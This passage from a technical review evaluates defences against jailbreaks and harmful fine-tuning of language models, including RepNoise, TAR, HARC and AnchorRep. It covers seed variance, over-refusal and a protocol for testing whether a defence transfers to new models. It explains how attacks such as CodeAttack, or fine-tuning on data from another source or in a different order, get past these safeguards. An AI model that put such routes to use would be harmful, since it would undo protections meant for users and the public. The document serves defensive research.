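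Chua and colleagues measured where three successful jailbreaks fall on these two directions in the original Llama-3.1-8B. DAN, which gives the model a persona, activates the harm direction but suppresses refusal. PAIR, which rewords the request, activates refusal but suppresses harm. Both leave one direction active, which HARC can link to the other. CodeAttack suppresses both, so its prompts look much like harmless ones. Once the model starts answering, both directions become active, but only moderately.

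Adding CodeAttack prompts to the harmful set might not solve this. The loss on them would be large, so they would strongly influence training. But HARC also has an opposing term that lowers both cosines on harmless prompts, and harmless programming tasks probably have hidden states similar to those of CodeAttack prompts. The two terms would then pull nearly the same states in opposite directions, and the model might start refusing ordinary coding requests.

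### RepNoise on another harmful dataset

RepNoise resists harmful fine-tuning on new topics, but mostly fails when the attacker's data comes from another source. Rosati and colleagues trained it on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers in 14 categories. They withheld five categories, including violent crime and privacy violations, then attacked with 1,000 examples from each. After the strongest of these attacks, harmfulness scores were between 0.74 and 0.80 for the undefended model and at most 0.14 for the defended one.

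They then tried a different task. DecodingTrust, their second dataset, contains the openings of toxic texts for the model to continue. The table gives scores after fine-tuning at three learning rates, from weak to strong:

| Defence trained on | Attacker trains on | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | BeaverTails | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
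| DecodingTrust | BeaverTails | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Nothing | DecodingTrust | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| DecodingTrust | DecodingTrust | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| BeaverTails | DecodingTrust | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

A defence trained on DecodingTrust protected well against a weak BeaverTails attack but little against a strong one. With the two datasets swapped, the defence made the weak attack more effective, raising its score from 0.40 to 0.63.

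A much smaller change also defeated the defence. HEX-PHI contains 330 harmful questions similar to those in BeaverTails, but it covers some different categories, such as malware. Fine-tuning on 100 BeaverTails examples left the defended model at 0.06, while fine-tuning on 100 HEX-PHI examples raised it to 0.74. The HEX-PHI answers came from a model that the team had already fine-tuned on BeaverTails, so they probably resembled BeaverTails answers in style, and changing the questions seems to have been enough to defeat the defence.

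Rosati and colleagues then added the other 230 HEX-PHI questions to the defence, and the score after the attack fell to 0.01. This suggests that defenders can fix such a gap once they know about it. However, the added training used a learning rate 15 times the original, and the team notes that very low scores on other models often came from incoherent text, so the repaired model needs a fluency check. All these results also come from single runs of a method whose outcomes vary greatly with the random seed.

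### A different source of borderline prompts

AnchorRep's harmless data consists of 500 Wikipedia passages and 200 safe prompts from XSTest, so only the XSTest prompts resemble what a user might ask. The preservation and KL terms apply to these prompts, but the repulsion term does not.

Wertheizer and colleagues replaced the benign training prompts with harmless but suspicious-looking ones from WildGuardMix, keeping the other Mistral settings the same. The swap quadrupled the average entry in the adapter's B matrix and raised the garble rate from 0% to 29%. They suggest that the WildGuardMix prompts lie closer to the harmful set in the model's hidden states. If so, shifting the hidden states for harmful prompts would also shift those for the borderline prompts, making the KL term less effective at keeping the model close to its original behaviour.

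The number of prompts may have mattered as well. The XSTest source has 250 prompts and the WildGuardMix source about 4,000. At four prompts per step, a 600-step run uses 2,400 prompts of all kinds, so it could repeat the XSTest prompts many times but not include every WildGuardMix prompt. Repetition may have made the KL term more effective.

The experiment also may not fully isolate the effect of the data. The paper gives the same two adapter figures, 0.0006 and 0.0024, when it compares other models with Mistral at too high a learning rate, so the two comparisons may share a run. A fairer test would use equal numbers of prompts from both sources and repeat each run at a lower learning rate.

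### Which prompts the repulsion term covers

Two people can use the same data and still train differently if they apply the change term to different parts of it. Wertheizer and colleagues tested this on Qwen-1.5-7B, with Llama-3 as the anchor. They measured attacks built on Qwen itself, on Llama-3 and on other models, and also how similar Qwen's hidden states on harmless prompts remained to Llama-3's, using CKA:

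| Prompts in the repulsion term | Attacks from Qwen | Attacks from Llama-3 | Attacks from others | CKA on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0.95 |
| Harmful and harmless | 14% | 19% | 16% | 0.42 |
| Harmless only | 44% | 5% | 2% | 0.74 |

Including harmless prompts greatly disturbed the model's hidden states on those prompts and weakened the defence. It may also have made transferred attacks easier. In the paper, attacks built on an undefended Llama-3 succeeded against an undefended Qwen only 4% of the time.

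The paper nevertheless says the wider coverage reduces safety only slightly, and uses it for Mistral because it causes less over-refusal. The Qwen test has no over-refusal figures, so it can't confirm that advantage. The Mistral recipe also doubles the number of steps when the term covers all prompts. Reproducing the recipe therefore requires matching the coverage and number of steps as well as the data.

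### Refusals in the retain set

The retain set can include harmful requests as long as the answers are refusals. Circuit breakers use such examples on Llama-3, pairing harmful requests with harmful answers in the harmful set and with refusals in the retain set. The preservation term then protects the hidden states behind the model's existing refusals, and the change term has to act mainly on the harmful answers, because they are what differs between the two sets.

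In Zou and colleagues' ablation, the extra refusals preserved chat quality but let slightly more attacks succeed, presumably because the refusals limit how much training changes the model.

RepNoise's main retain set consists only of refusals and other safe answers to harmful questions. After training, Llama-2-7B-chat fully answered 71.4% of safe XSTest prompts, down from 88.1%. Most of the difference came from partial refusals, which rose from 4.0% to 17.3%. The noise term may have contributed, but a retain set with no ordinary requests offers little protection against refusing safe prompts.

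Refusals also need replacing when the model changes. Rosati and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat write its own refusals, then used a classifier to remove unsafe ones. Another model may refuse in different words, so the old refusals would no longer represent the behaviour the retain set should preserve.

### Why correct labels can still cause over-refusal

A data mix can make a model refuse safe prompts even if every safe prompt in it has a helpful answer. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, trace this to conflicting gradients. For a borderline prompt, let $\rho$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. One small step on harmful examples, with learning rate $\eta$, changes it by about

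$$\Delta\rho \approx \eta\,\big(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}}\big)\cdot \bar g_{\text{harm}}$$

$g_{\text{refuse}}$ is the gradient of the ordinary next-word loss on a safe but borderline prompt paired with a refusal, and $g_{\text{help}}$ is the gradient on the same prompt paired with a helpful answer. $\bar g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient on harmful prompts paired with refusals. If $\bar g_{\text{harm}}$ is more similar to $g_{\text{refuse}}$ than to $g_{\text{help}}$, a training step on the harmful prompts makes the model more likely to refuse the borderline prompt too. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

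A training mix with equal numbers of harmful and borderline prompts can still favour refusal. Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, so the gradients on harmful examples point in similar directions and add up. Helpful answers vary much more, so their gradients partly cancel.

The analysis uses a loss on output text, so it applies directly to the refusal-text terms in AnchorRep and HARC. The formula also holds for a hidden-state loss if $\bar g_{\text{harm}}$ comes from that loss, but the sign of the result could differ and needs to be measured.

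Their method, GOAL, finds the ten main directions of the harmful gradients and removes those components from the gradients on borderline prompts. It also adds a hidden-state term that separates harmful prompts from borderline ones at the last layer. They trained with 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 borderline prompts, and compared GOAL with plain fine-tuning. These are the shares of safe prompts that each model answered:

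| Model and test | Original | Plain fine-tuning | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, OR-Bench Hard | 26.5% | 66.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, OR-Bench Hard | 20.0% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemma-7B, OR-Bench Hard | 62.3% | 58.1% | 70.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, XSTest | 80.0% | 89.8% | 95.1% |
| Llama-2-13B, XSTest | 75.1% | 89.8% | 92.9% |
| Gemma-7B, XSTest | 69.8% | 80.9% | 92.0% |

On both Llama models, most of the improvement on OR-Bench came from the data alone. On Gemma, plain fine-tuning with the same kind of data mix slightly increased refusals on OR-Bench. The effect of a data mix on over-refusal can therefore depend on the model. Loss weights that work on one dataset can also fail on another.

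### Training and testing on XSTest

The Gemma results also show why XSTest can be misleading. The training data included some prompts from both XSTest and OR-Bench Hard. After plain fine-tuning, the model answered 11 percentage points more of the held-out XSTest prompts, but 4 points fewer on OR-Bench Hard.

AnchorRep is a clearer case, because it trains on XSTest's safe prompts and reports refusals on the same prompts. When Wertheizer and colleagues varied Mistral's loss weights, 15 of the 20 settings raised refusals on OR-Bench Hard by more than 30 points but changed XSTest refusals by less than 8 points. All 15 would have met the team's limit on over-refusal if XSTest were the only test. Part of the gap may exist because OR-Bench is harder. But on Vicuna, training with the chosen recipe lowered XSTest refusals by 2.0 points and raised refusals on FalseReject, another set of safe prompts,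 by 12.8 points.

The KL term can also preserve existing mistaken refusals, because it applies whether or not the original model answered the prompt. Qwen-1.5-14B refused 22.0% of safe XSTest prompts before training and 22.8% after. For such a model, a small change in XSTest refusals can mean that training preserved the original model's mistaken refusals.

### Checks before reusing a data mix

1. **Search for overlap.** Compare the training and test prompts, including the borderline ones, and look for close paraphrases as well as exact copies. Keep at least one source of harmful prompts and one source of borderline prompts out of training entirely.

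2. **Run the untouched model on all the data.** Remove borderline prompts that it refuses, or give them helpful answers and train on those. A preservation term would otherwise protect the refusals. Replace refusals that came from another model with the new model's own.

3. **Look at the hidden states at the target layer.** Check whether each kind of attack that matters lies closer to the harmful set or to the harmless prompts. If it lies among the harmless ones, as CodeAttack does, the loss may not help against it. Check too whether the borderline prompts lie unusually close to the harmful set.

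4. **Measure the pull towards refusal.** On a few dozen borderline prompts, compute $(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}})\cdot \bar g_{\text{harm}}$ with the gradient of the full change term. If it is mostly positive, add borderline prompts with varied, helpful answers before raising the weight on the change term.

5. **Change one source at a time.** Train two short runs that differ only in the harmful source or only in the borderline source, with equal numbers of prompts and the same coverage for each loss term. Compare adapter size, garble rate and refusals on the held-out borderline source.

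6. **For a defence against fine-tuning, attack with data from another source.** Use questions that someone else wrote, as in the HEX-PHI test, and read some of the resulting answers to make sure that a low harmfulness score doesn't come from broken text.

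## Testing whether a recipe has transferred

A single training run on a new model can succeed or fail by chance, and so can a single attack on the trained model. The clearest evidence of this comes from defences against harmful fine-tuning, where the attacker has the weights and retrains them. Such attacks are harder to defend against than jailbreak prompts, but both raise the same measurement problems.

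### Random seeds can reverse a ranking

The random seed determines the choices that a training program makes by chance, such as the order of the examples. RepNoise withstood the strongest attack with only one of the three seeds that Rosati and colleagues tried. They also tested the same seeds against two weaker attacks. The undefended model scored 0.73 or 0.74 for harmfulness after each attack, and the defended one scored as follows:

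| Attack | Seed 42 | Seed 7 | Seed 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, medium learning rate | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 examples, high learning rate | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 examples, high learning rate | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

RepNoise looks perfectly stable across seeds under the weakest attack. Differences appear only when the attack is strong enough to break some of the models.

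The paper's other experiments use seed 42 unless otherwise noted. Rosati and colleagues chose this seed at random and did not try to optimise it, but they presumably also used it when searching for loss weights and learning rates. If so, the search could have picked settings that happen to suit that seed. They also report a significance test for their main results (p < 0.001), but it can't account for differences between seeds if all the runs used the same one.

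Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, compared RepNoise with their own defence, BECON. BECON flattens the loss on harmful answers around the released weights, so that an attacker's fine-tuning has little gradient to follow. To save computing time, they used one seed for their main comparison. RepNoise came out well ahead at two attack settings, so they ran both methods again there with two more seeds. The scores are the percentage of answers to 699 malicious questions that a moderation model judged harmful:

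| Attack | Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

RepNoise beat BECON only with the first seed, the one used in the main comparison. On average, BECON is ahead at 20 epochs and the two are about level at the higher learning rate.

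The new ranking is also uncertain. RepNoise's mean at 20 epochs comes from three runs with a standard deviation of 14.8, so its standard error is 8.6 points, which is larger than the 6.8-point gap between the methods. The rerun is weak evidence that RepNoise is worse than BECON on average, and much stronger evidence that its results vary more.

Nguyen and colleagues also favoured BECON in choosing which settings to rerun. They describe the two they reran as the two where RepNoise did better, but their main tables contain two more, at 50 epochs (43.4 against 50.2) and at a learning rate of 0.0005 (52.4 against 54.8). They did not repeat those, or any setting where BECON was ahead. If a team repeats only its disappointing results, some will improve by chance, while results that were good by chance remain uncorrected.

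RepNoise may also have started at a disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues used its published loss weights, but possibly on a model without safety training, since they call it Llama-2-7B and omit the "chat" that marks the safety-trained version. Rosati and colleagues had already found that RepNoise barely protects the version without safety training. After one strong attack, that version scored 0.73 with RepNoise and 0.74 with no defence.

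### The order of the attacker's data

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the original attacks on RepNoise with the released weights, code, data and harmfulness classifier, and reproduced the published scores. They also ran each attack five times with the attacker's training examples shuffled and nothing else changed. At the two higher learning rates, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. All five runs started from the same defended weights, so the variation came entirely from the attack.

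Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in TAR, a defence that trains against simulated attacks. At each training step, TAR fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, measures how much of the hazardous knowledge has returned, and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that less returns next time. TAR also penalises the squared distance between old and new hidden states on harmless text, so part of its loss is a hidden-state regulariser. Its first version was claimed to resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but Qi and colleagues found that changing the attack's random seed could be enough to defeat it.

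Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), who developed TAR, confirmed this in a later version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They traced it to their data loader, which had replaced the seeds they set with a default one, so every data order in the test attacks had already occurred in the simulated attacks during training. After they fixed this, results after 1,000 steps depended on the data order, but nearly all 500-step attacks still failed regardless of order.

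The two teams agree about what happens at 1,000 steps, and only a narrower claim about what happens at 500 steps remains. Such a claim can still be useful. Qi and colleagues compare it to the rating of a safe that can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, which isn't misleading because it specifies both the tools and the time.

Chance affects attackers and defenders differently. An attacker can simply try again. If one run of an attack succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds is

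$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

For $q = 0.3$ and five runs, this is 83%. The worst attack run is therefore more informative than the average. A defender can also train several times and release the best model, but someone who follows a published recipe only once gets a random outcome and needs to know how widely the outcomes vary.

Qi and colleagues found that several other small changes could drastically alter the results, including reimplementing the same fine-tuning attack and slightly changing its settings or the prompt template used for scoring. A second laboratory will often make all these changes without meaning to, so it should first reproduce a published result on the original model.

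### Unequal tuning

A method with more tuning will usually look better, even if none of the extra settings improves it. Suppose that every setting in a search is equally good and that scores vary between runs along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 6 points. On average, the best of 3 runs will then score about 5 points above the mean, and the best of 30 about 12 points above it. A comparison that gives the older methods 3 settings each and the new one 30 trials, as happened in one sweep over six families, could therefore produce a 7-point lead by luck alone. Training the winning settings again with new seeds and reporting only the new runs removes this advantage.

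*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a toolkit that searches for both attack and defence settings. For each pairing of a model and one of nine attacks, it tries 40 attack configurations and keeps the one that produces the most harmful answers without lowering accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, by more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search may choose an attack that badly damages the model's general abilities, as in one case where Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

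The first test covered 21 models, including released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with circuit breakers, the triplet loss, ReFAT, latent adversarial training and TAR. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored at least 0.74 after its worst attack. The triplet-loss model averaged 0.85 over the malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model. Its developers designed it to stop attacks at the time of use, so this result shows a limit of the defence but doesn't contradict their claims.

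In a second experiment, Hossain and colleagues trained seven defences themselves on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using each paper's default settings. This is close to a test of fixed-value transfer. TAR lowered the average score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models. Four other defences, including the triplet loss, stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

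They then searched for better settings on each model for two of the defences, Booster and a version of TAR. They chose these settings against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, then searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on the resulting models. Under the weak attack, retuning lowered Booster's score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Retuning also reduced the damage to general knowledge in five of six cases. Under the strong attack, every version scored at least 0.82.

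Whether Booster transferred to Qwen3-8B therefore depends on the test, and reporting only one result would be misleading. The default settings did not transfer. Retuned settings protected the model well against a weak attack, but neither the default nor the retuned settings withstood a strong one.

Hossain and colleagues report harmfulness and general knowledge but not over-refusal, so a defence that made a model refuse most safe requests could still look good in their tables. They also measure harmfulness with only one test, StrongREJECT. Changes in its scores after an attack correlate only moderately with changes in the scores of three other tests (0.54 to 0.71).

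### A test protocol

The following protocol puts these lessons in order. Nobody has yet applied all of it to a hidden-state regulariser.

1. **Fix the recipe on development models.** Use at least two models from different families. Before training any test model, write down every setting or the rule that computes it, along with the code version, chat template and method of counting layers. Write down what counts as a pass too, such as a maximum attack success rate and the largest acceptable rise in over-refusal. If a result on a test model leads to a change in the recipe, that model becomes a development model and the test needs a new one.

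2. **Hold out whole families, sizes and harm datasets.** If development used an 8B Llama, a 70B Llama tests the change in size and a 7B Qwen tests the change in family. A 72B Qwen then tests both together, and the first two results help to explain a failure.

Harm data should come from a different source, because a new sample from the same source may overlap with the old one. In RepNoise's main results, the defence and the attacker used the same examples, which is the best case for the defender. Nguyen and colleagues found that the commonly used subsets of BeaverTails overlap across training, attack and testing, so they built three separate sets.

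The retain set also needs checking. Tamirisa and colleagues found that theirs contained a significant amount of the hazardous material TAR was supposed to remove, which let users extract the knowledge with prompts. The weakness disappeared when they cleaned the data and retrained with the same settings.

Some attacks should also be held out of development. When one kind of attack broke early versions of TAR, the team added a short version of it to training. With that change, accuracy on hazardous biology questions after the full attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, close to guessing. This was a sensible fix, but the team could no longer use that attack to test how TAR handles new ones.

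3. **Compare reused and retuned settings at equal budget.** Train each test model with the published settings and with the best settings from a new search of fixed size, say 20 runs. Give each rival method the same number of runs, including one that uses only output text, and select settings on prompts that play no part in the final test. If the published numbers pass, the result is fixed-value transfer. If only the searched settings pass, it is retuned transfer. If neither passes, the recipe has not transferred within that budget, though a larger search might still succeed.

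4. **Run several seeds.** Train each final recipe with at least three seeds, and repeat each attack on each trained model with different data orders. Three training seeds are enough to expose a method as erratic as RepNoise under its strongest attack. If two runs in three fail, the chance that all three succeed is only $1/27$, or about 4%. They will often miss a rarer problem. If one run in ten fails, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time.

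5. **Report attack success, over-refusal, garbling and capability together.** All four should come from the same weights, and every run should have to pass on all four. Averages could otherwise combine one run that is safe but incoherent with another that is coherent but unsafe.

The results for TAR show why capability is on the list. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the released TAR model reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18%, against 45% for the undefended model. Garbling also matters after an attack, because a harmfulness classifier would probably give garbled text a good score. Rosati and colleagues give an example from a Qwen model with RepNoise. After harmful fine-tuning, the model answered a question about stealing corn with "Corn: corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn".

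6. **Adapt the attacks to the defence, and fine-tune the model afterwards.** An adapted attack uses knowledge of how the defence works. For a loss that pushes harmful hidden states away from their old positions, an attacker could search for prompts whose hidden states stay close to those positions. For a defence against fine-tuning, the attack search should include different learning rates, data sources and run lengths.

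The length of an attack can change the conclusion. In the single-seed comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, the harmful scores after 5 epochs were 1.0 for BECON, 13.0 for RepNoise and 42.6 for TAR. After 100 epochs, all three were between 52 and 56. A curve over the whole run is therefore more informative than a single point. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing open-weight models, tracks safety and capability throughout fine-tuning and summarises them in a measure called the tamper resistance integral.

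Harmless fine-tuning needs its own test because it can undo a defence that looked sound, as it did for Flow at layer 8. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR models on economics texts, accuracy rose by five points on economics questions but only from 28.1% to 30.1% on hazardous biology. They used one low learning rate, so a customer who uses a higher one might see a different result.

Harmless fine-tuning can also make a later harmful fine-tuning attack more effective. Rosati and colleagues trained RepNoise models on five harmless writing tasks and then applied their weakest attack. After one of the tasks, the attack produced a harmfulness score of 0.27, compared with 0.08 without the harmless training.

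7. **Publish failed runs.** List every model and seed, including runs that crashed or that the team abandoned early. Five successes mean something quite different if there were three failures as well, and other people need the failed settings to avoid repeating them.

The full protocol takes a lot of compute. Testing one model takes about 20 runs for the search, three with the published settings and three with the searched ones, before any rival methods are run. AnchorRep takes at most half an hour per run on a 7B or 8B model, so the total would be up to about 13 hours of training on one GPU. At 70B, the search may require more compute than a team has. The team could then test only the published settings at that size and limit its claim accordingly.

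### How many families are enough

Suppose that a recipe fails on a share $p$ of model families. The chance that it passes on all of $n$ independently drawn families is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p_{\max})^n = 0.05 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Families tested, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
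| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Five successes out of five are therefore compatible with a recipe that fails on almost half of all families. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 5% requires testing 59 families without a failure. If the five successes came from eight attempts, the observed failure rate is 38% and the upper bound is 71%, so the failed runs need to be public.

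There may not be 59 separate model families worth testing, but a smaller population doesn't help much. Suppose only 20 families matter and a team tests five chosen at random. If all five pass, the most the team can conclude at the same confidence level is that no more than eight of the other 15 would fail. For someone with a particular model in mind, testing that model is a better use of time than trying to lower the general bound.

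The same formula applies to prompts. If none of 100 independent attack prompts succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate of similar prompts against the tested set of weights is 3%. This bound does not apply to another seed or model family, and it is too low if the prompts are near copies of each other, as many in AdvBench are.

An invented example shows where extra effort helps most. Suppose that attack success has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between families, 10 between seeds and 30 between single prompts. With $F$ families, $S$ seeds for each and $P$ prompts for each run, the standard error of the overall average is

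$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2}{F} + \frac{10^2}{FS} + \frac{30^2}{FSP}}$$

Testing five model families with one seed and 100 prompts each gives a standard error of 8.2 points. Increasing the prompts to 1,000 lowers it only to 8.1, and training three seeds per family lowers it to 7.2. Using those 15 training runs on 15 different families instead lowers it to 4.7. Repeated seeds are still necessary on some models, because otherwise we can't tell whether a failure is due to the model family or the particular run.

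### Why related families count for less

The calculation assumes that results from different model families are independent, but models with different names can be closely related. Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama, and Zephyr is a fine-tuned Mistral. Developers also copy each other's designs, train on much of the same public text and sometimes use text generated by other companies' models. If a recipe works on one model because of something that model shares with a second, success on the second adds less evidence than an independent result would.

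A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. For $n$ models in groups of $m$, where results in the same group have correlation $\rho$, the effective number of independent models is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If test results within a model family have a correlation of 0.8, ten models from two families of five provide about as much evidence as 2.4 independent models. If all ten pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 72%, compared with 26% for ten unrelated models. Nobody has measured this correlation for hidden-state regularisers, so the 0.8 is only an illustration.

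Researchers also choose popular models with downloadable weights that fit on their hardware, rather than sampling families at random. Most experiments with these losses use Llama, Mistral or Qwen. The bound applies at best to models like these, and may not cover a mixture-of-experts model or one that reasons at length before answering.

### Grading two published claims

HARC and AnchorRep both come with claims of generality, and the evidence for each is strong in places where the other's is weak.

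| Requirement | HARC | AnchorRep |
|---|---|---|
| Settings fixed before the test models | Unclear; Llama and Qwen share one set | No; the team tuned on all five models |
| Held-out families | None confirmed | None |
| Held-out sizes | 70B and 72B, if the settings stayed the same | None |
| Repeated runs | Three seeds on each small model | Four more samples of harmful prompts, with attack success only |
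| Over-refusal and garbling | Over-refusal, but no separate garble rate | Both |
| Attacks with access to the weights | About 160 harmful examples undo it | Success of input-vector attacks falls by 4 to 42 points |
| Failed settings published | Few | Many |

HARC gets a provisional grade of fixed-value transfer between two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The repeated seeds make luck an unlikely explanation for its success on either model. The grade is provisional because Chua and colleagues may have chosen the loss weights with both models in mind. Even if one model played no part in that choice, a single success gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate across families. The two large models add good evidence that the protection survives a change of size, although refusals of safe prompts rose on both. The broader claim about five families gets no grade because the team trained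 models from only two.

A fairly small experiment of nine runs would improve this, training one model each from Mistral, Phi and Gemma with the existing settings and three seeds. If all three models passed, the upper bound for new families would fall to 63%, which is still high. A failure on any of them would be at least as useful as three passes, since the geometry is already known and might help explain the failure.

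AnchorRep counts as retuned transfer on five models from four families, since the team tuned on all five. Wertheizer and colleagues did hold out one source of harmful prompts, HarmBench. Mistral accounted for most of the overall gain there, and Qwen showed no gain. Their reporting is the better of the two. They give garble rates, several tests of over-refusal and dozens of failed runs, which show how narrow the range of good settings can be.

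Their depth rule is ready to be tested on a sixth model from a new family. One arm would use 50% depth, a repulsion weight of 1.0 and the other settings from whichever of the five models is most similar, all unchanged. A second arm would keep the depth at 50% but allow 20 runs to search for the other settings, and a third would allow the same number of runs to search for the depth as well. If the second arm did as well as the third, the depth rule would have passed its first independent test, even if the first arm failed.
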